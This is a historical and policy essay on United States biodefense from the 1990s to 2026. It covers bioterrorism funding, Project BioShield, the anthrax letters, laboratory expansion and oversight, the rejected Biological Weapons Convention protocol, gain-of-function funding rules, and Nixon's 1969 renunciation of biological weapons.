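Lederberg had worried about germ warfare since the 1960s and sat on the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. Susan Wright's *Terrorists and biological weapons* (2006), a history based on government documents and nine interviews, follows his campaign to protect civilians. In 1990 he asked the president's national security adviser what would happen if Iraq used germ weapons on American civilians, and officials set aside some antibiotics for Washington. In 1993 he urged the Pentagon to write a civil defense plan with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). But the Pentagon had planned only for protecting troops, and its leaders thought the danger to civilians was hypothetical.

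In March 1995 a Japanese cult, Aum Shinrikyo, killed 12 people in the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin. Investigators found that it had also tried and failed to spread anthrax. Richard Clarke, a White House official who shared Lederberg's fears, then drafted a clause in a secret presidential directive giving the highest priority to defense against terrorists with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The directive put the Public Health Service, part of HHS, in charge of planning the medical response. That July Lederberg told some 400 officials that natural and deliberate epidemics posed "essentially identical problems", so the same research would serve against both. His argument gave health agencies a reason to want the job and later helped persuade Congress that the money could not be wasted.

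D. A. Henderson, who had led the global effort to eradicate smallpox, joined the campaign in March 1998. He asked the government to add 20 million doses of smallpox vaccine to its stockpile and to build the capacity to make more at short notice. He also wanted much more money for state and local health departments, which he considered too weak to handle any epidemic.

Ken Alibek had been deputy director of Biopreparat, the supposedly civilian network that hid much of the Soviet germ weapons program. He defected in 1992, and the CIA kept him out of sight until February 1998, when he told ABC television that Soviet weapons could have killed everyone on Earth several times over. Alibek had less faith in vaccines than Henderson, because a vaccine protects against only one disease or a few. He told Congress to fund research on drugs that strengthen the body's general defenses, and later ran a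 company that did this research with federal money.

President Bill Clinton met seven experts, whom Lederberg had helped to choose, on April 10, 1998, with the cabinet watching. Clinton was already worried, partly because he had read *The Cobra Event*, a thriller about an engineered virus. Its author had taken advice from several of the officials then warning the White House. After the meeting, Frank Young, a former head of emergency preparedness at the Public Health Service, suggested that the experts ask for about $100 million a year. Lederberg wanted at least five times that, and the group requested almost $2 billion over five years, including $420 million for a stockpile of drugs and vaccines. Only Barbara Rosenberg, a biologist, used the meeting to argue for strengthening the international ban on biological weapons. Two of the others worked for companies that stood to gain, one in gene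 sequencing and one in smallpox vaccine.

Wright argues that the link between terrorism and germ weapons was not obvious at the time, and that the people warning of bioterrorism created it. They treated Aum as a precedent, though its scientists had large sums to spend and still failed to make a working biological weapon. They also used the idea of the "rogue state" to explain where terrorists would get a weapon they could not make. Above all, they asked how vulnerable Americans were and seldom asked who wanted to attack them this way. Brian Jenkins, a terrorism specialist at the RAND Corporation, objected that vulnerabilities are infinite. Congress's auditors complained in 1997 and again in 1999 that nobody had properly assessed the threat before funding a response. A study of 269 reported uses of biological agents in the twentieth century found 27 substantiated terrorist cases. In the only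 one known to have hurt anyone, a cult in Oregon put salmonella in salad bars, and nobody died.

The warnings may even have drawn al Qaeda's attention to biological weapons. In 2001 a reporter in Kabul obtained a computer containing an April 1999 letter from Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy. Al-Zawahiri wrote that al Qaeda had noticed such weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

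The campaign did win money, with HHS funding against bioterrorism rising from $15.9 million in fiscal 1998 to $173.1 million in 1999 and $278 million in 2000. Donna Shalala, the health secretary, said that public health had for the first time been "integrated directly into the national security system". Several critiques, including the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Bad Medicine for Biological Terror* (2000), had little effect on Congress. The sums were still small by Washington standards and well short of what Lederberg wanted.

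### Dark Winter and the anthrax letters

On June 22 and 23, 2001, former officials gathered at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, to act out a smallpox attack. A Johns Hopkins University center that Henderson had founded organized the exercise, called Dark Winter, with three other institutions. Former senator Sam Nunn played the president, and Governor Frank Keating of Oklahoma played himself. The players learned of smallpox cases in Oklahoma City, then in other states. They had 12 million doses of vaccine, which soon began to run out, and they argued about closing borders and using troops to enforce quarantine. After two simulated weeks, 16,000 people in 25 states were sick and 1,000 were dead. The organizers projected that without more vaccine, deaths could reach a million.

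Those numbers depended on the assumption that each early patient would infect about ten others, which is higher than most estimates from real outbreaks. The exercise also assumed a successful attack, so it could not show how likely one was. The exercise was much better evidence that the government had too little vaccine and no clear idea of who was in charge. Clarke had staged a similar exercise for cabinet members in 1998, after his superior advised him to scare them. Nunn and others described Dark Winter to congressional committees that summer, but Congress created no large program in response.

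The terrorist attacks of September 11 and the anthrax letters of that autumn changed this. Someone mailed anthrax spores to news organizations and two senators, infecting 22 people and killing 5, according to *Emerging Infectious Diseases*, a review from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID). The FBI later attributed the letters to a scientist at an American Army laboratory. Congress, which had received the scientists' requests, was now also a target, and one Senate office building closed for about three months.

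The letters fitted the skeptics' predictions at least as well as the alarmists'. In 1999 Bruce Hoffman of RAND had suggested that the most likely attack was a deliberately small one that caused enormous fear. But the scientists, unlike the skeptics, had plans ready. In November 2001 Henderson went to HHS to run a new office of public health preparedness. The same month the department ordered 155 million doses of smallpox vaccine, although the attacker had used anthrax, which does not spread from person to person. In January 2002 President George W. Bush signed a $2.9 billion bioterrorism bill. According to *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories, $1.1 billion of it was for preparedness, disease surveillance and hospital capacity.

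### Where the money went

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, added up federal spending on preventing biological weapons and defending against them. The figures below are in millions of dollars, and the Pentagon's share is calculated from them.

| Fiscal year | HHS | Defense | Homeland Security | Project BioShield | All agencies | Defense share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
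| 2001 | 324 | 734 | 40 | none | 1,327 | 55% |
| 2002 | 2,980 | 1,046 | 85 | none | 4,970 | 21% |
| 2003 | 4,035 | 1,053 | 119 | none | 5,604 | 19% |
| 2004 | 3,704 | 1,246 | 1,038 | 885 | 7,206 | 17% |

The Pentagon had more than half of the biodefense money before the attacks. Its biodefense budget then grew by 70 percent in three years, while HHS's grew more than elevenfold. The Department of Homeland Security, which opened in 2003, took over older programs from other departments, so not all of its growth was new money. Project BioShield, a fund for buying drugs and vaccines, has its own column because Congress gave the money to Homeland Security for HHS to spend.

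Total spending peaked at $9.5 billion in 2005, when BioShield received about $2.5 billion, and then settled between $6 billion and $7 billion. The center puts the total for the eight years to 2008 at $48.3 billion, including the amount requested for 2008. HHS accounts for 57 percent of that total, the Pentagon for 21 percent and Homeland Security for 6 percent, with BioShield again counted separately. Less than 2 percent went to preventing other countries and groups from getting biological weapons.

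Later totals are hard to compare because the programs merged with wider ones. The government kept no official total, so Watson and Watson (2017) made their own in *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs*. They estimated that the government would spend $12.9 billion that year on what they call health security, which includes pandemics and nuclear accidents. About 13 percent, or $1.7 billion, was specifically for bioterrorism. More than half was for preparing for any kind of emergency, and some of that would also help after an attack. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense complained in *Budget Reform for Biodefense* (2018) that each department negotiates its own budget and nobody matches the total to a strategy. BioShield has lasted, and Congress gave it $825 million for fiscal 2024.

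### Project BioShield

Drug companies had little reason to develop a treatment for smallpox or inhaled anthrax, since almost nobody has either disease. Bush proposed in January 2003 that the government promise to buy such products, and Congress passed the Project BioShield Act the next year with very little opposition. The act lets HHS sign a contract for a product still years from completion, and the company normally gets most of the money on delivery. Congress set aside $5.593 billion in advance for the ten years to 2013, so that companies would not have to worry about annual budgets.

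According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act*, HHS committed about $3.3 billion of the BioShield money to products against anthrax, smallpox, botulism, radiation and nerve agents. Congress took back or transferred another $2.3 billion, although the money was meant to be protected from annual politics. The first large contract was for a new anthrax vaccine and went to a small company called VaxGen for $877.5 million. It ended in 2006 when VaxGen missed a deadline, and HHS bought more of the existing vaccine instead. *The pharmaceuticalisation of security* (2014) credits the program with adding eleven new products to the national stockpile but says its overall success is debated.

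The act divided control between the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The secretary of homeland security decides which agents are a "material threat" to the country, and HHS decides which drugs and vaccines BioShield will buy against them. BioShield can't buy them for any other agent. The act also settled a dispute over the stockpile by returning it to HHS, about eighteen months after Congress had moved it to Homeland Security in 2003. Homeland Security therefore kept a say in which threats qualified, while health officials kept most of the spending and the daily decisions.

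### Why the Pentagon did not take over

The armed forces mostly did not compete for biodefense, even though its budget was growing. Securitization theory suggests they would have, as they did over the environment after 1989. Frank L. Smith III argues in *American Biodefense* (2014) that they held back because American officers think of war in terms of bullets, bombs and blast, which he calls a kinetic frame. Disease does not fit this frame, so the services neglected biodefense or lumped it together with other unconventional weapons under a single acronym. HHS had a biomedical frame, in which research, surveillance and stockpiles were the natural response to germs of any origin.

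According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' review of the book, Smith sets this explanation against two others. The first is that policy simply follows threats, in which case the military should have prepared for an enemy it believed had biological weapons. The Gulf War is good evidence for Smith here. Kadlec's *Renewing the Project BioShield Act* (2013) reports that the Pentagon had only limited stocks of drugs and vaccines for its troops during that war, although it expected Iraq to have such weapons. The second is that policy follows competition between bureaucracies, which would have led the Pentagon to fight for the money. Its lukewarm response to Lederberg supports Smith against this explanation too.

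A simpler explanation for part of the pattern is that the Pentagon's job was to protect soldiers, while Congress wanted to protect civilians. But that does not explain why the Pentagon did so little for soldiers, a neglect that did not end completely after 2001. The Government Accountability Office's *DOD Medical Countermeasures* (2014) found that the Pentagon had received about $4.3 billion since 2001 for drugs, vaccines and diagnostics against biological agents. NIAID alone received slightly more than that for biodefense research in the three years from 2003 to 2005.

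Security institutions gained in absolute terms, but HHS, a civilian department, gained far more. The simple version of the thesis, that alarm about a technology sends money mainly to the armed forces, is therefore wrong here. In 2018 the White House also made the health secretary chair of a new Biodefense Steering Committee, which coordinated the departments involved. It is harder to say whether HHS still set its own priorities once it had the money.

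### The microbiologists' letter

In March 2005, 758 microbiologists published an open letter in *Science* to Elias Zerhouni, the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which includes NIAID. All had received or helped review NIH grants in bacteriology or mycology. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, had organized the letter and searched the NIH database for grants that mentioned the main bioweapons agents, such as anthrax and plague. He found 33 from 1996–2000 and 497 from 2001 to January 2005.

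Meanwhile, grants for other microbes had fallen. UCSF (2005), where several signers worked, reported a 41 percent drop for microbes that biologists study as models of how cells work. California Healthline's *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds* reports a drop of 27 to 41 percent for basic research on bacteria, including those that cause tuberculosis and syphilis. The signers argued that money was moving from diseases that kill many people to ones that hardly anyone catches. Another 77 scientists who worked at NIH soon made similar criticisms, as Miller reported in *NIH scientists criticize agency*, and Zerhouni agreed to meet the organizers.

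NIAID replied in *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005) that Ebright had counted grants from only four review panels, while the number of panels handling bacterial physiology had grown from 21 to 30. It also argued that the database was a poor tool for the purpose, because many abstracts mention plague in research on other subjects, and that the second period was eight months shorter than the first.

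The complaint about the shorter period is correct, but adjusting for it only reduces the drop from 41 percent to about 32 percent. The point about panels is much stronger, because work that had moved to panels Ebright did not search would look as if it had been cut. NIAID's own figures show no general collapse. Its budget outside biodefense grew from $2.0 billion in 2001 to $2.6 billion in 2005, about as fast as the rest of NIH, and the number of research grants outside biodefense rose slightly, from 3,242 to an estimated 3,280. Applicants had nearly the same chance of success in biodefense as outside it.

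But the same figures show that the institute's direction had changed. Its biodefense budget rose from $42 million to $1.66 billion, or from 2 percent of its total budget to 39 percent, and accounted for about 71 percent of the institute's budget growth in those years. Ambitious young microbiologists could see that biodefense was expanding, even without cuts to tuberculosis grants.

NIAID also argued that the administration had already decided to spend the money on biodefense, and that the Pentagon or Homeland Security would have received it if NIH had not. This is probably true, and it means the signers could not have had the $1.5 billion a year for basic bacteriology. By making this argument, NIAID also admitted that the White House had chosen the purpose of the money before it chose the agency.

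Scientists from universities, industry and government helped NIAID write the research plan in 2002. They ranked microbes partly by a military criterion, how easily an enemy could spread them. Smallpox, which had infected nobody since 1978, was in the top category. Lower categories included influenza, drug-resistant tuberculosis, bacteria that cause food poisoning and, later, the SARS coronavirus. NIAID reported that between 2000 and 2004 its funding for outside research rose by 270 percent for salmonella and 105 percent for tuberculosis, partly with biodefense money. Research priorities had become security priorities, but health officials interpreted them broadly enough to fund a good deal of ordinary medical research. The Office of Naval Research had interpreted military priorities in a similar way when it funded physicists in the 1940s.

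### What public health gained

Lederberg had promised that preparing for an attack would help against natural disease, and some of the benefits are clear. In 2006 Congress created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), an office in HHS, partly to fix the weaknesses of BioShield. BARDA awarded $959 million between 2010 and 2019 for work on new antibiotics, which many drug companies had abandoned, according to *Landscape of Push Funding in Antibiotic Research*. When mpox, a relative of smallpox, spread in 2022, the United States could use a vaccine that the government had paid to develop against smallpox, although few doses were ready at first.

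COVID-19 tested the biodefense program on a larger scale. The BioShield Act had given HHS a procedure for allowing the emergency use of drugs and vaccines that the Food and Drug Administration had not yet approved, and Americans received the first COVID-19 vaccines under it in December 2020. BARDA, which already had experience paying companies for unfinished products, financed several of the vaccines. Researchers studied the virus in high-security laboratories that NIAID had built with biodefense money. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had awarded Moderna up to $25 million for work on RNA medicines in 2013, and in 2020 military officers handled much of the vaccine program's contracting and logistics.

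Tools for making and approving drugs quickly were thus very useful, but the rest of the system did worse. The 2002 funding had let many public health laboratories hire staff and buy equipment, but *Giants on Clay Feet* describes this as only a brief surge. Federal preparedness grants to states fell by more than a quarter between 2002 and 2019, before adjusting for inflation. HHS had spent heavily on anthrax vaccine for the stockpile but had not replaced the masks it used up in the 2009 influenza pandemic. It had also paid Emergent BioSolutions, which made the anthrax vaccine, to keep a Baltimore factory ready for a pandemic. In 2021 workers there contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine, and regulators halted production for months.

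Henderson had asked for stronger health departments as well as vaccines, and Congress found the departments easiest to cut. A stockpile is easier to defend because it is meant for a specific threat and its manufacturer lobbies for it. County epidemiologists are useful in every outbreak, but spending on them is harder to justify in a quiet year because it isn't tied to a particular enemy.

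## What biodefense did to secrecy, laboratory risk and limits on research

Researchers have to grow anthrax to develop a vaccine against it. A biodefense program therefore puts dangerous microbes in more laboratories and gives more people access to them. If part of the work is secret, a foreign government may suspect that the program is really preparing an attack. The United States took on both risks after 2001, when anthrax letters prompted it to expand its biodefense program. According to the FBI, the anthrax in those letters came from an American biodefense laboratory.

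### The anthrax investigation

The FBI and the Justice Department spent more than eight years on the case. In August 2008 they named Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had long studied anthrax at the Army's Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Ivins had died of an overdose on July 29, when he was the only suspect, according to an official statement in beSpacific's *AP*. His lawyers maintained his innocence, and no jury heard the evidence. In February 2010 the Justice Department closed the case and issued a 92-page summary concluding that Ivins had acted alone.

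Investigators relied partly on genetics. The Harvard National Security Journal (2010) quotes the Justice Department's claim that they had "conclusively determined" that the spores in the letters came from a batch Ivins had made and kept. At the FBI's request, a committee of the National Academies reviewed the science, and in February 2011 it found this claim too strong. It concluded that the genetic evidence was consistent with Ivins's flask as the source but did not prove it, and that science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The department replied the same day that its case had always rested on the investigation as a whole. Its *Amerithrax Documents* include, for example, a chart of the hours Ivins spent in his laboratory at night.

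The case against Ivins is circumstantial, and some of his colleagues never accepted it. It is more certain that the spores came from a research laboratory, because the strain circulated mainly among such laboratories. The campaigners of the 1990s had expected terrorists to get germ weapons from a hostile state, and few had worried about the government's own vaccine researchers. If the FBI was right, the attacker was one of the people trained to handle anthrax, and the response trained many more.

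### More laboratories and more people

American guidelines sort laboratories into four biosafety levels. Level 3 is for microbes that can spread through the air and cause lethal disease, such as anthrax. Level 4 is for the most dangerous microbes, such as Ebola. These typically had no vaccine or treatment when the laboratory building boom began. Officials call both levels high-containment. After the anthrax letters, NIAID reported a shortage of such laboratories, and Congress paid for more, many of them at universities.

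The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (2007) that the number of level 4 laboratories had risen from 5 before the attacks of 2001 to 15, including at least one still in planning. GAO could not count the level 3 laboratories because none of the twelve federal agencies it surveyed was responsible for tracking them all or knew how many there were. It later estimated that there were 1,495 high-containment laboratories as of 2010, according to The Verge. By then more than 10,000 people had federal approval to handle the most tightly regulated microbes and toxins.

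GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) traces the lack of a plan to the emergency of 2001. Each agency estimated its own needs and built what Congress would fund, and nobody assessed what the country required. Eight years later, no official could say whether the United States had too few laboratories or more than it could run safely. GAO asked the president's national security adviser to put someone in charge of finding out. Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says* reports that in 2014, after safety lapses at the CDC, GAO found that still no federal body was responsible and called the oversight fragmented and self-policing.

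Experts told GAO that every such laboratory carries some risk from human error, so the total risk rises with the number of laboratories. If, for illustration, each one had a 1 in 500 chance of a serious escape in any year, five laboratories would have about a 1 percent chance of at least one escape, and fifteen about 3 percent. The real increase may be larger, because new laboratories have less experienced staff.

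Most laboratory incidents were minor. Texas A&M University failed to report that workers had been in contact with dangerous microbes, and a new level 4 laboratory at the CDC lost power in 2007 after construction workers cut a cable. The most damaging case GAO examined was the 2007 escape of foot-and-mouth virus from a research site at Pirbright in Britain, which infected cattle on nearby farms. GAO accepted that accidents were rare. Some risk would have remained without new laboratories, because doctors and researchers would still have had to handle dangerous samples, sometimes in worse facilities. GAO's strongest complaint was that nobody had compared the benefit of another laboratory with the risk it added.

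### Secret threat assessment

The Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans these weapons, lets countries keep dangerous microbes in types and quantities justified for protective or other peaceful purposes. Whether a laboratory may legally hold a microbe can therefore depend on whether its government means to use it for a vaccine or a weapon. Christian Enemark calls this the problem of intent in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*. Outsiders can't observe intent, so they have to infer it from what a government does and how much it hides.

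On September 4, 2001, a week before the September 11 attacks, *The New York Times* revealed three secret American projects. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. A Pentagon agency had assembled a small germ plant from commercial equipment to see whether terrorists could do so unnoticed, and had run it with harmless bacteria. The Defense Intelligence Agency was planning to reproduce an altered form of anthrax that Russian scientists had described to check whether the American vaccine worked against it.

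The Bush administration answered that all three projects were defensive and that the treaty allowed them. Officials also said the model bomb lacked parts it needed to work as a weapon. The bomb was the hardest project to defend, because the treaty's ban on equipment for delivering germs has no exception for protective purposes. Some officials had raised this problem inside the government. If inspectors had found the same projects in Iraq, U.S. officials would almost certainly have called them a weapons program.

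After the anthrax letters, such work grew and spread beyond the armed forces. The new Department of Homeland Security planned a National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center at Fort Detrick, partly to study what attackers might do. In February 2004 its deputy director, Lieutenant Colonel George Korch, described the plans at a Pentagon workshop on pest control. According to *Biodefense Crossing the Line*, anyone could still download his slides from the workshop's website in April, but the link then stopped working.

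Leitenberg, Leonard and Spertzel (2004) had unusual authority to object. James Leonard had led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty, and Richard Spertzel had worked at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick before inspecting Iraq's germ program for the United Nations. Milton Leitenberg was an arms control scholar at the University of Maryland. They argued that some of the tasks on the slides, which went well beyond detecting known agents, could amount to developing weapons under the name of threat assessment. Even if the purpose was innocent, they thought other countries would see the work as weapons development.

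Officials replied that a defender has to know which attacks would work, that the center would handle only small quantities, and that government lawyers would check its projects against the treaty. Defenders do need this knowledge, because drugs stockpiled against the wrong microbe are useless. The legal checks are harder to evaluate, because the lawyers worked for the same government and much of what they reviewed was classified. Homeland Security also decides which threats BioShield covers, so a security agency influences civilian health spending through evidence that outsiders often cannot see.

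The Arms Control Association's *Biological Threat Assessment* argues that this research creates a "biological security dilemma", in which one country's defensive work frightens others into starting programs of their own. It adds that thieves could steal any new pathogens or know-how. Ken Alibek, who worked in the Soviet program, later recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the United States was secretly breaking the treaty too, which offers some support for the dilemma. But Soviet leaders had other reasons to want the weapons, and there is no public evidence that the center at Fort Detrick caused any country to start a program.

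More openness would help, but it probably would not stop a government that wants a pretext from making accusations. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of biological weapons work at Ukrainian public health laboratories, although Washington had for years publicly acknowledged funding them. The United Nations said it knew of no such program.

In 2005 Bill Frist, the Senate majority leader, called bioterrorism "the greatest existential threat we have in the world today". He wanted a research effort that would dwarf the Manhattan Project, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons*. Congress did not go nearly that far, but Frist's language shows how hard it had become to argue for less secret research.

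### The protocol the United States rejected

The Biological Weapons Convention has no system for checking compliance. From 1995 its members negotiated a protocol to add one, and by the spring of 2001 they had a complete draft. The draft would have required countries to declare certain biodefense programs, high-containment laboratories and vaccine plants, and to accept visits from an international inspectorate. A country that suspected another of cheating could have asked for an investigation.

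On July 25, 2001, Ambassador Donald Mahley told negotiators in Geneva that the United States would not accept the draft protocol. According to *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), the government believed that the protocol would not improve its ability to verify compliance and "would put national security and confidential business information at risk." An official report the same day, Kellerhals's *Proposed Biological Weapons Protocol Unfixable, U.S. Official Says* (2001), names biological defenses among the things at risk. It also mentions joint controls on exports of sensitive equipment, which some governments had hoped the protocol would loosen. The talks soon collapsed, as Whitehair and Brugger recount in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*.

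Mahley was right that biological weapons are very hard to verify. A small plant can make vaccine one month and a weapon the next, and a cheater who expects a visit can clean up. Supporters of the protocol aimed only to make cheating riskier and more expensive. Leonard, who testified alongside Mahley at a House hearing two weeks before the rejection, admitted that the draft was imperfect. He still thought that "our interests would be served and our security enhanced" by finishing it, according to the official account in *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001). Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001) called the rejection "a huge mistake based on illogical assessments" in the subtitle of their critique.

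Inspections could be too weak to catch a cheat and still expose secrets, as the Americans objected, because a visitor to an American laboratory could learn something valuable about its defenses without being able to prove that a Russian laboratory was innocent. But the secrets at stake included the projects that became public six weeks later. Administration officials told *The New York Times* that the need to keep such work secret had been a significant reason for rejecting the protocol.

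The United States rejected the protocol before the September attacks and the anthrax letters, so fear of either cannot explain the decision. The government did not change its mind after the attacks, and in December 2001 American diplomats proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate. The protocol would have opened the country's biodefense programs to foreign inspectors, a stronger restraint than any of the domestic rules that followed.

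### The select-agent rules

Congress was more willing to regulate laboratories at home. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, it told HHS to list "select agents", the microbes and toxins that could seriously threaten public health, and to regulate their transfer between laboratories. A laboratory that already had anthrax and never shipped it did not have to register.

The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 barred certain people, including some foreigners and people with criminal records, from receiving or transporting select agents. It also criminalized possessing a biological agent in a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose could justify. The bioterrorism law of 2002 extended registration to every laboratory that holds or uses a select agent, and gave the Agriculture Department similar powers over agents that threaten crops and livestock. Anyone who needs access to select agents must pass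 an FBI check, and laboratories must write security and safety plans, report thefts and releases, and allow unannounced inspections. By the spring of 2009, the CDC had referred 48 organizations for possible violations, and 13 of them had received fines totaling just under $2 million.

The rules also apply to government laboratories, which must register and whose staff go through the same individual checks. Federal, state and local bodies are exempt only from the separate FBI check on the organization. The main weakness in inspection is that the CDC and the Agriculture Department regulate select agents and also run laboratories that use them. In 2017 GAO found that the program lacked independence and did not meet its standards for effective oversight, according to The Scientist.

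The rules are also better at keeping strangers out than at stopping a trusted employee. The FBI searches databases for records such as convictions, links to terrorism and long involuntary psychiatric commitments. Ivins kept his access for years after the letters. Some laboratories have added their own programs to monitor staff reliability, but as of 2009 nobody had evaluated whether these worked.

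The select-agent rules mostly control who may hold a microbe and how they must guard it. They require advance approval for a few kinds of experiment, but otherwise let scientists and their funders decide what research to do.

### Advice and a funding pause

HHS set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in 2004, on the advice of a National Academies committee, to consider research that could be misused. In December 2011 the board asked two journals to leave details out of papers about bird flu. It reviewed revised versions a few months later and agreed the journals could publish them. The board can advise on work in government and university laboratories, but it cannot stop an experiment or a paper.

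The bird flu papers started a long dispute over gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a microbe new abilities, such as spreading more easily, often to learn what might evolve in nature. In October 2014, after the lapses at the CDC, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to people, and asked scientists already doing such work to stop voluntarily. NIH later let about half of the affected projects continue. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced an extra review for risky grants, according to The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017).

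The pause applied to federal money, so it covered the government's own laboratories as well as universities, but not companies spending their own money. The head of a funding agency could also exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security. The pause did limit the state while it lasted, but the officials who imposed it could also end it, and later did so.

Policies issued in 2012, 2014 and 2017 likewise relied on the terms of federal funding, as did a stricter White House policy issued in May 2024. According to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), the 2024 policy sent more experiments to special review, though fewer than an earlier proposal would have. It took effect in May 2025, the same week that President Trump ordered officials to replace it and to suspend dangerous gain-of-function work in the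 meantime.

### The policy of July 2026

The deadlines in Trump's order passed without a replacement, which disappointed critics of gain-of-function research whom Reason (2025) interviewed. The White House approved the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) on July 20, 2026, replacing all of the earlier policies.

Earlier rules mostly sent risky projects to review, but the new policy bans federal funding for some of them. It lists seven outcomes, such as making a microbe more harmful or easier to spread, or recreating an extinct one. The ban covers experiments that are meant to or are substantially likely to produce one of these outcomes and could seriously harm society. If such an outcome is only possible, a new government review board must examine the experiment before an agency can fund it. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules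 can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

The policy also bans funding for research in "countries of concern" and for work with foreign institutions and people on a list that the director of national intelligence helps to draw up. These provisions treat foreign rivals as the danger, and they restrict cooperation with other countries more than American research. The ban on the seven outcomes is closer to true restraint, because it applies to Americans whatever a rival does.

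As written, the policy applies to the government's own programs, since it covers every federal agency that funds life-science research and the scientists in federal laboratories. It does not prohibit developing medical defenses against biological weapons. An agency head can also seek a review within 30 days for work that is "critical to national security", after consulting the president's science and national security advisers, but the ban stays in place during the board's faster review. Officials decide whether a secret project meets the definition, and the board omits from its public reports anything that might compromise national security. Outsiders will therefore find it hard to tell whether the Pentagon and Homeland Security follow the same rules as a university.

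Many scientists think the policy's definitions are too vague. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, as saying that the policy's effects could "range from too permissive to too restrictive", depending on how agencies apply it.

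The early effects support the worry about overreach. About 40 projects that officials suspended in 2025 remain paused, roughly half of them on tuberculosis, according to a Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps potentially dangerous projects on hold until the agency sets its own requirements. Agencies were due to issue detailed guidance by mid-November 2026, and research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up review committees.

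Private research is largely outside the policy. Institutions that take no federal money are only strongly encouraged to follow it and warned that refusal may count against them if they later apply for funds. The White House acknowledges that a complete ban would need a new law. Other recent measures have the same gap. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending its biosafety rules from genetic engineering to all biohazards, but only at institutions it supports. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* notes that a new policy on screening synthetic DNA orders also covers only federally funded science. According to GAO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026), the government's general laboratory safety manual is only advisory. For a privately funded company, the select-agent rules are still the main binding limit,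 and they apply only to microbes and toxins already on the list.

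## When security arguments have led states to limit a technology

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, which the United States had spent 25 years developing, even though the Soviet Union had promised nothing in return. This was a far larger limit than any of the laboratory rules that followed the anthrax letters. The people who persuaded Nixon argued that the country would be safer without the weapons, so the decision is strong evidence against the idea that security arguments always strengthen the armed forces.

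### Meselson's argument

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, spent the summer of 1963 at the new Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. He was assigned to work on nuclear weapons in Europe, but he knew nothing about them and asked to work on chemical and biological weapons instead. In *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, a Statecraft interview he gave at 94, he recalls visiting the Army's laboratories at Fort Detrick. A colonel showed him a tall building with false windows and said the Army made anthrax spores there. When Meselson asked why, the colonel said anthrax would be cheaper than nuclear weapons.

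Meselson thought the low cost of biological weapons was an excellent reason for the United States to stop developing them. They would add little to its strength because it already had nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were also so expensive that few countries could build them, which was to America's advantage. A "super cheap strategic weapon" would let much poorer countries threaten American cities, and American research would show them that it worked. He compared developing one to finding a way to make hydrogen bombs for a dollar each.

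In securitization theory's terms, the nation was still the referent object. But the threat was the spread of the weapon, and the United States could not protect itself from that by building more weapons.

For years the argument had little effect. Meselson wrote papers for the agency, but the White House was too busy to take them up. The subject reached senior officials only when the German defense minister asked for authority to use American chemical weapons stored in Germany. Meselson's main advantage was his friendship with Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, whose office was next to Meselson's laboratory. After Nixon won the 1968 election and chose Kissinger as national security adviser, Kissinger and Meselson ran into each other at the Boston airport. Kissinger asked what he should do about "your thing", and Meselson offered to write him some papers.

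Meselson also gave Kissinger *The Andromeda Strain*, a novel about a deadly organism from space. Kissinger later told Meselson that he had passed it to Nixon and that it had made a big impression. Thirty years later another thriller helped persuade President Clinton to spend more on biodefense, so fear of germs can support different policies.

Meselson mostly avoided raising public alarm. He briefed senators in a closed session, talked to their aides and circulated his papers privately, because he worried that frightening articles would interest people in biological weapons. Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote in a 1999 letter that al Qaeda's enemies had drawn its attention to these weapons, which suggests that Meselson was right to worry.

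### The review of 1969

The administration had other reasons to look at the subject. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near an Army test range in Utah after an aircraft sprayed nerve agent. The next year members of Congress attacked an Army plan to carry old gas weapons across the country by train and dump them at sea. Other governments criticized the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Most of this criticism concerned chemicals, but people usually discussed chemical and biological warfare together, as "CBW".

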